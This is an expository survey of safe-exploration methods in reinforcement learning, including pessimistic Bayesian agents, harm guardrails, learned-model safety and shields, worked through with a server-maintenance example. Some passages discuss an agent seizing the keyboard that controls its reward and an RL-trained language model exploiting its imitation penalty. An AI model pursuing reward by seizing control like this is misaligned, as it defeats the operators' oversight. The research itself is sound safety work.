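Shinde and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. Their robot knows only the probabilities of its next state, so it may visit a new state only if it is guaranteed to get there and back through safe states, whatever happens. If the thermostat sometimes overshot by a degree, the cooling agent could at first ask for an increase of only 2 degrees instead of 3.

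*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies an agent that knows which states are forbidden but not where its actions lead. For each action in each state, the agent starts with a list of possible next states, which must include the true one. It acts only within a safe set, or "feasible zone", that it would never leave, whichever listed states followed its actions. As it explores, it crosses off next states that its data contradict. It can also cross off next states for actions it has never tried, if they would break the Lipschitz condition.

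Yang and colleagues prove that once the agent is using the largest zone its lists allow, the zone can grow only if the agent can shorten lists outside it. This requires some form of continuity, because all the agent's data come from inside the zone. The process reaches an equilibrium when the zone yields no more useful data and is already as large as the lists allow. The equilibrium zone can leave out some of what is truly safe. In tests on standard control tasks, their algorithm reached equilibrium within a few iterations and broke no constraints. But they assume that each run can begin in any state, which is not possible on a live server.

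### Practising somewhere harmless

Distance is easy to define for a thermostat but hard to define for commands, because a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by a single word from one that deletes a database. Roderick and colleagues use analogies instead of physical distance. Their agent receives a function that matches the possible results of one action with those of another, and a number Δ that limits the total difference between the probabilities of the matched results. In their example, a tightrope walker practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before walking a high one. If the two ropes behave identically, Δ is 0, and everything the walker learns on the low rope applies to the high one.

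The server's equivalent of a low rope would be a staging server, a copy with no real customers that the administrators can rebuild at will. The agent also needs to know a lower bound τ on the probability of each possible result of an action. Otherwise it could never be sure that it had seen every possible result. Roderick and colleagues require Δ to be at most τ/4 when the agent relies on analogies to find a way back from a new action.

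Let τ be 4%, so that Δ is at most 1%. If a command can erase the live database, it does so at least 4% of the time, so it erases the staging copy at least 3% of the time. The chance of seeing no erasure in 152 practice runs is then below 1%. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, reaching the same confidence takes about 61,000 practice runs.

With a safe starting set and these analogies, the agent has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never taking a dangerous action, however long it runs. It also learns to do nearly as well as the best safe policy. In 2021 Roderick and colleagues tested the method, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, on a grid world and a platform game, and it reached no unsafe states. Three standard exploration methods, given the same analogies but no safety rule, reached averages of 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states in the grid world.

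A false analogy is as dangerous as a value of L that is too small. If the staging server keeps its backups on a separate disk and the live server does not, the agent will learn from practice that command D does no lasting damage.

### Starting from a safe policy

Operators sometimes cannot say which states are safe but have a routine that works. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how much such a routine helps. The agent works in episodes of H steps and starts without knowing the transitions, rewards or costs. In every episode, the expected total cost of its policy must stay within a budget b. A policy is strictly safe if its expected total cost, c₀, is below b.

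Suppose each episode lasts one day, with a cost of 1 for each hour that an overheating alarm sounds and a daily budget of b = 2. The operators' routine has an average cost of c₀ = 1. The agent begins by following the routine, and each day it estimates the routine's cost, adding a pessimistic margin for whatever it has seldom observed. Once this estimate drops below 1.5, halfway between c₀ and b, the agent can be sure that some other policies also fit within the budget. It then considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most 2 and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it ever runs meets the budget, which Liu and colleagues call zero violation. Its regret over K episodes grows roughly with √K.

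The guarantee is weaker if the agent knows that a policy with cost c₀ exists but not which policy it is. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm tightens the budget by a margin that shrinks over time, and raises the penalty for costs whenever the estimated cost plus the margin exceeds the budget. Early policies can still exceed the budget, but the total excess stays below a constant however long the agent runs. Earlier algorithms for the same setting guaranteed only that the total excess would grow no faster than about √K.

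That constant can be huge. Leaving out fixed factors and logarithms, it depends on the expression

H⁴|S|³|A| / (b − c₀)²,

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a gap of 1 between b and c₀, this comes to 40 million. When the agent knows a safe policy, the expression limits the number of episodes for which it may have to follow that policy before trying anything else. When it doesn't, the expression limits the early period in which the tightened budget may be impossible to meet. These are worst-case bounds, and real runs may be far shorter, but they show what the known policy buys. The agent pays for its early ignorance by waiting instead of by breaking the limit.

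"Zero violation" here applies to each policy's average cost, so a single episode can still go over budget. In the weaker result, episodes under budget can also offset episodes over budget. Both results assume that every episode starts afresh, so they suit costs such as hours of alarm much better than permanent losses.

### Safe sets that cannot grow

An agent may also learn nothing from an action it knows to be safe. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives a simple example in which an action is a list of numbers. The agent multiplies each number by an unknown weight and adds up the results, and the action is safe if the total stays within a limit. The only action the agent knows to be safe is the list of all zeros. Its total is zero whatever the weights are, so repeating it teaches the agent nothing about them. If the agent instead knows that all sufficiently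 small actions are safe, it can use them to learn the weights, and the paper gives an algorithm whose regret then grows only a little faster than √T over T rounds.

One general result applies to an agent that starts with a set of actions known to be safe and must stay safe with high probability. If every action outside the set might still be unsafe even when the agent knows the safety quantity exactly for every action inside it, the agent can never leave the set. If the best action in the set is also worse than the best safe action overall by some amount c, the agent's regret over T rounds is at least cT.

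This can happen in the server room. Suppose headroom falls to exactly 1 at 23°C, stays below 1 until extra fans start at 26°C, and climbs back to 4 at 28°C. The thermostat can jump straight from 23°C to 28°C, and 28°C is safe. But even if the agent knows the exact headroom at every setting up to 23°C, the Lipschitz condition allows a value as low as 1 − 10 = −9 at 28°C, so the agent can't confirm that 28°C is safe. If the warmer setting would save an extra 30 cents an hour, the agent stays safe but forgoes that saving forever, and no algorithm could do better without new information or some risk.

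Sridharan and Yoo's agent chooses a series of actions in a setting where the state never changes. This is an MDP with a single state, so the obstacle remains in MDPs generally. They also show that the difficulty largely disappears if the total violation only has to grow more slowly than T. Under that rule an agent could try 28°C, which would be reasonable only if overheating did no lasting damage.

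### How little information is enough?

An agent can learn a great deal about some systems in a very short time. In *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) consider a machine whose state x changes smoothly at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control the agent applies. The function f, which describes how the machine drifts by itself, is completely unknown. The agent does know where the safe region lies, because it knows a function φ(x) that is at least 0 inside the region and negative outside.

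Ray and colleagues first prove that knowing only the current state is not enough to guarantee safety, even if the agent knows g exactly. If the machine starts on the edge of the safe region, where φ = 0, then for any control the agent picks, some possible drift f overpowers it and pushes the machine out at once. As with the two servers, the agent must choose before it has any evidence to distinguish the possibilities.

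An arbitrarily short stretch of recent history can be enough. The agent can calculate from the last moment's motion how fast φ is changing under the control it has just applied. This rate already includes the effect of the unknown drift, and the agent then only has to correct the control.

For example, suppose the room's headroom is falling by 3 units a minute, and the agent knows that each extra unit of cooling adds between 0.2 and 1 unit a minute to headroom's rate of change. To make headroom rise by at least 1 unit a minute, the agent has to add 4 to that rate, so it adds 4/0.2 = 20 units of cooling. This may be five times what it needs, but it works in every case the agent considers possible. The agent never has to learn f as a whole, and the history it needs does not grow with the number of variables that describe the machine.

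In a simulation of a turning vehicle, Ray and colleagues' method kept the vehicle within its safe region throughout training. The vehicle sometimes left that region when trained with an ordinary learning algorithm or with the well-known method Constrained Policy Optimization. But the proof assumes that the agent can observe the motion without error, correct it instantly and apply as much control as the calculation requires. If the chiller can add only 10 units of cooling, the guarantee no longer holds.

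The agent must also know roughly what its controls do, at least the direction of each control's effect and the range of its strength. An operator can supply this information for a chiller or a steering wheel, but the agent lacks it for the four unlabelled commands on the server. Erasing a database is also sudden, so there is no gradual decline for the agent to measure and correct.

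## Can an agent avoid dangers that nobody has described?

An agent that expands a known safe set needs someone to define danger, whether as a headroom limit, a forbidden state or a budget for alarms. A server's operators can describe only the dangers they have thought of. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that needs no such description. It considers a range of explanations of how its world works, judges each plan by the plausible explanation under which it would turn out worst, and lets a mentor decide when every plan looks terrible.

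### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent starts with a collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The collection can be infinite. The models don't have to be MDPs, so one of them might describe a server that changes its behaviour after its thousandth restart. Each model ν has a prior weight w(ν) above zero, and the weights add up to 1. After every step, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability its model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. This is Bayes' rule, and the new weights are called posterior weights.

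The agent then ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It ignores the rest. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these top models predicts, and it follows the policy whose lowest value is highest:

π* = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M(β) of V(π, ν, h) ].

Here M(β) is the set of top models, and V(π, ν, h) is the value of policy π in model ν after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

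Suppose the server's disk is nearly full and the maintenance agent has found a large folder named "old". It can delete the folder or leave it alone, and it has three models of what would happen.

| Model | Posterior weight | Value if it deletes | Value if it leaves the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The folder is junk | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2. The folder holds the only copy of the customer data | 0.07 | 0 | 0.6 |
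| 3. The folder is junk, and the server will fail for good unless it goes | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that averages over the models gives deleting the folder a value of 0.84 and leaving it alone a value of 0.58. It therefore deletes the folder, with a 7% chance of destroying the data.

The pessimistic agent's choice depends on β. At β = 0.85, model 1 is enough, because 0.90 exceeds 0.85. Deletion then looks best. At β = 0.95, the agent has to add model 2, which brings the total to 0.97. Deletion now has a worst case of 0 and leaving the folder has a worst case of 0.6, so the agent leaves the folder alone. At β = 0.98, all three models count and both options have a worst case of 0. The agent then has no acceptable plan and defers to its mentor.

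New evidence can change the set of top models even if β stays the same. Suppose a log shows that some program has just read the folder, an event with a probability of 90% under model 2 and 10% under each of the other two. The weights become about 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02, so even an agent with β = 0.85 now has to consider model 2.

The agent can also defer to the mentor when it has an acceptable plan. Besides its world-models, it keeps a collection of models of the mentor's policy. At each step it picks one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan, and defers if X > Y + Z, where Z is a positive random number. It always defers if Y = 0.

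In the example with β = 0.95, Y is 0.6. If the agent is sure that the mentor would delete the folder, X is 0.9 under models 1 and 3 and 0 under model 2. With Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.93 × 0.15, or about 14%. If the mentor then deletes the folder and the server keeps running, the agent can discard model 2.

This rule also solves the earlier two-server problem. The X-safe and Y-safe servers each have a weight of 0.5, so the agent considers both for any β of 0.5 or more. Both commands then have a worst case of 0, so the agent lets the mentor go first.

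### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result, the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem, concerns events that have never happened. An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, such as all those in which the last action erases the only copy of the customer data. Let μ be the true world-model. The theorem gives a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

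that the agent never causes E for the first time, where c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. This is a lifetime guarantee for a single run with no resets. Only the mentor can set the precedent.

The proof relies on a second model, μ_E, which matches the true world, μ, exactly until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, c_E. If β is close enough to 1, the top models must include μ_E, and any plan that causes E at the next step has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then follows a better plan if it has one and defers otherwise.

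The protection can fail if a misleading run of evidence lowers the weight of μ and, with it, the weight of μ_E. Cohen and Hutter show that the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, which gives the bound above.

This works even if nobody writes E down, because the agent's collection contains every world-model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory, including μ_E. The agent doesn't know that losing the data is bad, but it has never seen the data lost and cannot rule out that the loss would end all reward. The proof also shows that one setting of β covers many events at once. Protection can fail only if the weight of μ falls, so with the same overall probability, a β that protects against one event also protects against every other event whose c_E is at least as large.

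The theorem has four conditions:

- The true world must be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter point out that the collection can be broad enough to make this assumption harmless.
- A program must be able to detect the event within the chosen limits on time and memory. Designers need to know roughly how hard the event is to detect, but not how to define it.
- β must be high enough for that event. The more complicated the event, the higher β has to be.
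- A mentor must be available whenever the agent defers. If the mentor erases the data, the theorem still holds, so people also have to trust the mentor not to.

The third condition is strict. Under a common type of prior, each extra bit in a model's program halves the model's weight. Suppose that adding E to the true model takes 20 bits, so c_E is about one in a million, and that μ starts with a weight of 0.5. To keep the risk below 1%, 1 − β must be about 5 in a billion, which makes β about 0.999999995. If E takes 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-character sentence, β needs about 300 nines after the decimal point. The description can be much shorter if the true model already represents the customer data. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which can raise w(μ) but leaves c_E unchanged.

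The theorem also covers only actions that cause an event E immediately, as Cohen explains in a forum post (michaelcohen, 2020). "Taking an action that will eventually cause E" is an event too, but it may be much harder to detect. In the earlier example, command D destroys the only stored copy of a decryption key, and the data become unreadable at the next restart. The agent would avoid D if a program within the limits could recognise destroying the key as an event. But if the only event simple enough to count were the database becoming unreadable, the theorem would not rule out the agent running D.

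### What the agent gives up

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They give no limit on how long either will take. The comparison assumes the mentor starts from whatever situation the agent has reached. Matching a mentor is a much lower standard than asymptotic optimality, so this agent doesn't have to try everything.

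The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although the reward is 1 for heads and only 1/2 for tails. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. The mentor makes both choices often, so pessimism doesn't stop the agent from learning which has the higher reward.

Nobody can run this agent with a rich collection of models. Even approximating the posterior weights requires checking many programs against the whole history, and planning requires searching through every possible future. michaelcohen calls it "definitely not tractable". According to the paper, better methods for approximate Bayesian reasoning would help this agent along with every other Bayesian one. The post suggests an adversary that takes each plan and searches for a simple model that fits the past but makes the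 plan look bad. It also acknowledges that such shortcuts might ruin the safety results, which seems likely if the adversary's search misses μ_E, since the whole proof depends on that model.

A second objection is that an agent cautious enough to be safe may be useless. Rohin Shah, commenting on michaelcohen's post, says that with a high enough β the agent may always defer to the mentor. In the post, michaelcohen acknowledges that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that at a safe setting it may never become much better than a human. Cohen and Hutter reply in the paper that a 99% pessimistic agent can still exploit any pattern that its observations make 99% certain, and they suspect that people miss such patterns very often. This reply is reasonable for β = 0.99, but the theorem can require a β with eight or even three hundred nines.

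Cohen and Hutter also argue that less pessimism may be enough in practice. Suppose an agent considers two explanations for its reward, one in which it depends on how satisfied the operators are and another in which it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. The second explanation predicts a very high reward for seizing the keyboard, and the first predicts a very low one. An agent that takes both seriously leaves the keyboard alone, so β only has to be high enough to include two fairly probable models. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and say that, in the spirit of pessimism, people should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

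A pessimistic agent also treats harmless novelty the same way as harmful novelty. At midnight on New Year's Eve, any command would be the first of a new year. If one of the agent's top models predicts that such a command ends all reward, every plan has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent defers to its mentor. The mentor runs something ordinary and the rewards continue. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall to zero, so an ordinary reward is enough to refute the model, and the agent can discard it for good. The agent needs only one question to learn that the new year is harmless, but a working server constantly produces new software versions, customers and errors, and each may need a separate question.

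Precedents can also be too broad. Once the mentor has deleted one obsolete database, "deleting a database" has a precedent. "Deleting a database that has no backup" remains unprecedented, but that event takes more bits to describe and needs a higher β. Shah's example is a big red button that the agent will probably never press unless it has seen the mentor press it. Once the agent has seen that, the theorem protects only against more specific ways of pressing the button that have not yet occurred.

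### Imitation and the probability of harm

If the mentor is trustworthy, an agent might imitate the mentor. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model to earn reward but penalise it for straying from a base policy that predicts human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, which averages over many models of the person it imitates.

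The proof uses the same kind of twin model as the precedent theorem, but here the twin makes the agent less safe. For every model of the person, the collection contains another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward by any means. The imitator has no evidence against this twin, so it must assign some probability to behaviour the person would never engage in. A reward-seeking agent can then adopt that behaviour for only a small penalty, especially if the event is simple to describe. The pessimistic agent is protected because it plans for the worst case among its models, whereas the imitator averages them.

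More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, the researchers found that an agent trained with the penalty exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which they summarise as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Like the pessimistic agent, it is intractable in its exact form, and they could not test it.

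*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes another method derived from this idea, a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action before the agent takes it. For each theory of the world, the guardrail multiplies the theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. Its estimate is the probability of harm predicted by the theory with the largest product.

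In the folder example, suppose model 2 gives a 100% probability that deletion causes harm and the other two give 0.1%. Multiplying each model's weight by its probability of harm gives 0.0009, 0.07 and 0.00003, so the guardrail picks model 2 and reports 100%. A weighted average would have been about 7%, and a guardrail that used it with a 10% limit would have allowed the deletion. Bengio and colleagues prove that the estimate from the model with the largest product is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory has a prior weight above zero. For other kinds of data, they derive bounds that hold with a chosen probability.

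Unlike the precedent theorem, this method needs a variable that represents harm. Developers don't have to define harm precisely, because the guardrail can remain uncertain about what a written rule means. But the guardrail can't work without some description of harm, and the researchers leave the question of how to supply one to future work.

### Pessimism with a learned model

Several methods that do run on computers and robots apply the same worst-case reasoning to a learned model. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) all study agents that learn over many episodes. The agent doesn't know exactly where its actions lead, so it uses its data to learn a prediction and a margin of error for each action in each state. It treats every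 model within those margins as plausible. A cost function measures danger, and a policy counts as safe if its expected total cost stays within a budget.

A conservative policy replaces the mentor. All three methods assume that the agent starts with something safe, because no data can show beforehand that the first episode will be safe.

| Method | What the agent needs at the start | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
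| As and colleagues (ActSafe) | At least one policy known to stay within budget | With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy stays within budget; after finitely many episodes, the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach |
| Wendl and colleagues (SOOPER) | A known policy that stays within budget in every model plausible at the start | The same safety guarantee; regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes |
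| Vignola and colleagues (SBSRL) | At least one policy that stays below budget by a fixed margin in every model plausible at the start | As for ActSafe, but with probability at least 1 − 2δ |

The proofs use Gaussian processes and require the same kind of regularity as the work on known safe sets. The larger experiments use neural networks instead.

ActSafe works in two phases. In the first, the agent ignores its task. It considers only policies that would stay within the safety limit under even the worst plausible model, and runs the one that should take it where its model is least certain. The new data shrink the model's margins of error, so more policies qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to earning reward, still choosing only from the safe policies.

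As and colleagues tested ActSafe on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe had no safety violations over ten episodes of exploration. A version that used its average prediction instead of a pessimistic one broke the safety limits, as did an exploration method with no safety rule. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward below that of both alternatives.

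In harder tasks, where a simulated robot learned from camera images, ActSafe broke the limits much less often than the methods it was compared with, but still broke them occasionally. Those runs also began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which nothing penalised unsafe behaviour. This phase made up less than 5% of the data, and As and colleagues compare it to a supervised trial period. An agent on a live server, though, could erase everything within 200,000 unsupervised commands.

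SOOPER lets the agent work on its task from the beginning, with a conservative policy as backup. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes the action and then hands control to the conservative policy. If the total exceeds the budget, the conservative policy takes over immediately. For example, if the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, it can take an action with an estimated further cost of 5, but not one with an estimate of 7.

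The agent practises in its learned model, where a run ends whenever this rule would trigger a handover to the conservative policy. The agent then receives only the reward that policy is guaranteed to earn, so it learns to avoid handovers when it can safely do better. As its model improves, fewer of its actions trigger a handover. Unlike ActSafe's guarantee, SOOPER's regret bound also limits how much reward the agent loses while learning.

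Wendl and colleagues trained conservative policies in simulators that differed from the test environments, then let SOOPER improve on them in five tasks. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training in all five, and it matched or beat every other method that stayed within budget. They then tried it on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, each from a different random start, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the original policy while staying within budget.

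Both methods have to find the worst of infinitely many plausible models. This usually can't be done exactly, so in practice they use penalties or other approximations. Vignola and colleagues' method, SBSRL, instead draws a finite number of models at random and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in every one. With enough draws, at least one model is very probably close to the truth, and the reduced budget allows for the remaining error. SBSRL also explores differently, requiring that each new policy be expected to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. The agent stops exploring once no safe policy can meet this requirement.

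More draws make it more likely that at least one is close enough to the truth. If each draw has a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 draws give a 95% chance that at least one is. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their pendulum and cart tests, which gives the same 95% only if each draw has a chance of about 9.5%. They acknowledge that the number of draws their theory requires can be very large, and report that far fewer worked in practice. Their main tests also used a faster sampling method that the theorem does not cover.

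In those tests, SBSRL had no violations over five training runs, while a version that checked only the average prediction broke the limits in both tasks. One of the two other sampling methods tested slightly exceeded the limit of 1.5 on the cart, by at most 0.025 on average. On the same kind of race car, a neural-network version with only five models improved on its starting policy and stayed safe in all three training runs. Safety was measured by the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. Vignola and colleagues say that their theorems do not cover this version.

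The precedent theorem doesn't apply to any of these methods either. They are pessimistic about where an action leads, but they rely on a cost function to define which outcomes are bad. If the server's cost function counts only hours of overheating, erasing the database has zero cost in every plausible model, so a policy that erases it passes the test. These agents lack a model like the one Cohen and Hutter's agent has, in which the erasure ends all reward.

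An extension by Wendl and colleagues comes closest to avoiding dangers that nobody has described. Their agent can learn the cost function from experience, and it adds a penalty to actions whose cost or effects it cannot yet predict well. This discourages it from trying an unfamiliar command, whatever the command does. But the penalty shrinks as the agent gains experience, and if no sensor records data loss as a cost, the agent will learn to assign a low cost to erasing databases. The penalty may also be too small from the start if the network treats the new command as similar to a familiar one.

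A single episode can still go badly, as with the earlier cost budgets. When this happens on the race track, someone can put the car back at the start. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave learning without such resets as an open problem.

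## How is a shield built when the environment is only partly known?

The pessimistic agents described so far are cautious in how they plan. A shield is a separate component between an agent and its environment that removes or replaces actions it rates as too dangerous. The agent can then use almost any learning algorithm, because its safety depends on the shield alone.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two positions for a shield. A preemptive shield sits before the agent and gives it a list of allowed actions at every step. A post-posed shield sits after the agent and replaces only its unsafe choices. On the live server, a preemptive shield would offer the maintenance agent only A, B and C. If the agent chose D, a post-posed shield would run A instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026)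 calls the two types pre-shields and post-shields.

A post-posed shield also works on a finished policy designed without a shield in mind. During training, though, it's unclear what the agent should learn from choosing D when the shield runs A instead. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the agent for choosing D or crediting D with the reward that A earned. Neither option guarantees that the agent stops choosing D, so the shield must stay in place after training.

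### What the original method needs

Someone has to supply two things before training starts. The first is a safety specification, a precise statement of what must always or never happen, written in a formal language called temporal logic. The second is an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model with finitely many states that covers every safety-relevant behavior the real environment might show. The abstraction doesn't need exact probabilities.

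Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. To build the shield, their algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always picks the worst flow that the abstraction allows. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still win the game afterwards. It therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres before the valve may close again.

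They prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. The proof covers only environments that fit the abstraction, so if the real inflow reaches 3 litres a second, the tank can overflow even when the shield works as designed.

For the server, the abstraction would have to specify that D can lead to a missing database and that A, B and C cannot, which is what the agent doesn't know. Pranger and Könighofer built a toolkit that connects shields to standard reinforcement learning software, and they name a model of the environment as the remaining requirement. Methods that learn a shield from failures relax this requirement, but they need failures to learn from.

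### Estimating the probabilities

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the original kind of shield blocks every action with any chance of leading to failure. If each restart carries a tiny risk, the shield blocks all restarts. A probabilistic shield instead calculates each action's risk, meaning the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It blocks the action if the risk exceeds a limit θ.

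This calculation needs transition probabilities. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows the transition graph (which next states are possible after each action) but not how likely each next state is. Their method builds on a shield that Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute from a fixed set of old records. It has five steps:

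1. Count how often each action in each state has led to each next state.
2. Turn the counts into intervals. If the agent has tried an action N times in a state, the probability of each next state is the estimate plus or minus η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ), where δ limits the chance that the interval misses the truth. An MDP with intervals in place of exact probabilities is an interval MDP.
3. Calculate each action's worst-case chance of staying safe over the next h steps.
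4. Block every action whose worst-case risk exceeds θ.
5. Let the agent continue, and recompute the shield as data arrive.

The third step works backwards from the end of the horizon. Let V₀(s) be 1 in every safe state, and let Vₕ(s) always be 0 in an unsafe one. For the other states,

Qₕ(s, a) = min over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′) Vₕ₋₁(s′), and Vₕ(s) = max over a of Qₕ(s, a).

Suppose the agent has restarted the server 1,060 times, and 10% of the restarts left it in a degraded state. From that state, even the safest behaviour has a 40% chance of data loss within the horizon, while a normal restart is followed by no risk. With δ = 1%, the interval for the probability of a degraded restart runs from 5% to 15%. The worst-case risk of data loss is therefore 0.15 × 0.4 = 6%, which is above θ = 5%, so the shield blocks the restart. After 6,600 restarts with the same 10% rate, the interval would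 run from 8% to 12%. The worst-case risk would then be 4.8%, and the shield would allow the restart.

When no action passes, the shield allows every action whose worst-case risk is within a small margin κ of the lowest. If every action looks equally bad, as can happen before there are any data, it allows all of them.

### Results in five simulated tasks

Brorholt and colleagues ran each version of their method 100 times in five tasks. They set θ at 5% over the next 100 steps and updated the shield every 1,000 episodes. Their default intervals need less data than the formula above but have no statistical guarantee. They compared the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent penalized for each failure and with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities.

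During training, the adaptive shield allowed about as many failures as the oracle in most tasks. The unshielded agent generally failed more often, especially in the crossroads and gravity tasks. Until the first update, the adaptive shield relied mainly on its fallback rule, because every action seemed unsafe. The table shows how often the final policies failed.

| Task | Danger | Episodes that end in failure, with the adaptive shield |
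|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Another plane that changes height at random | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Slipping towards a predator | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Falling into one of several holes | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | A road that earns more but can end in disaster | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Crashing into a gravity well | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the final policy failed in 40.1% of crossroads episodes and 99.2% of gravity episodes. But shielding lowered the reward. In gravity, the average reward was 30.35 without a shield, 19.86 with the oracle shield and 8.27 with the adaptive shield. The oracle shield's failure rate was 4.5%, close to the adaptive shield's, so roughly half of the lost reward was due to not knowing the probabilities.

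The aircraft result exceeds the 5% limit. The other plane's random movements take longer to learn than a fixed obstacle, and the shield kept using its fallback rule most of the time.

A shield can also fail because its horizon is too short. In crossroads, a shield with a horizon of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and the final policy failed as often as the unshielded one. With a horizon of 100 steps, the shield blocked that road. Likewise, if D destroys the decryption key on the server and the next restart is 1,000 commands away, a shield with a horizon of 100 commands would not block D.

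### How many tries does it take to certify an action?

Suppose the agent has run a command 1,000 times without a failure. With δ = 1%, η is √(5.3/2,000), or about 5.1%, so the command could still fail about 5% of the time. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes about 26,500 runs without a failure.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same margin whatever the true rate is, so it requires more tries than necessary when failures are rare. An exact calculation is simple when no failure has occurred. If a command fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N tries is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1%, this drops below 1% at N = 459. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact interval of this kind, the Clopper–Pearson interval, but allows for errors in both directions, so it would need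 528 tries instead of 459.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 99% confidence | Tries needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Tries needed with the exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,060 | 90 |
| 1% | 26,500 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 2.6 million | 4,600 |
| One in a million | 2.6 trillion | 4.6 million |

To be confident of all the intervals at once, Galesloot and colleagues divide δ by the number of transitions, using Boole's inequality again. This adds fairly little to the number of tries needed, because δ appears inside a logarithm. If a δ of 1% is divided among 10,000 transitions, the exact count for each rises from 459 tries to about 1,375. But every suspect command needs its own tries in every state, so four suspect commands in 1,000 states would take about 5.5 million tries.

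The agent has to run these tries on the suspect command itself, and the test works only because a dangerous command would probably cause harm during it. If a command erases the database 1% of the time, there is a 99% chance that it does so at least once in 459 tries, and the agent would discover the danger by losing the database.

### Too cautious or too trusting

A robust shield assumes the worst-case probabilities within its intervals. Before there are any data, the intervals run from almost 0 to 1, so any command that could cause a failure has a worst-case risk of nearly 100%. If the agent has some safer option, the shield blocks the command. A blocked command produces no data, so its interval never narrows, and the shield may block it forever even if it is harmless. As Brorholt and colleagues explain, the shield can't distinguish a command known to be risky from one with too few data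 to judge.

An optimistic shield assumes the best case instead. It allows almost everything at first and blocks an action only when the evidence shows that it is dangerous. Suppose D always erases the database and θ is 5%. With Hoeffding intervals and δ = 1%, the lower end of D's interval rises above 5% only after D has erased three databases. If D erases the database only 20% of the time, reaching that point takes about 118 tries, of which about 24 erase the database.

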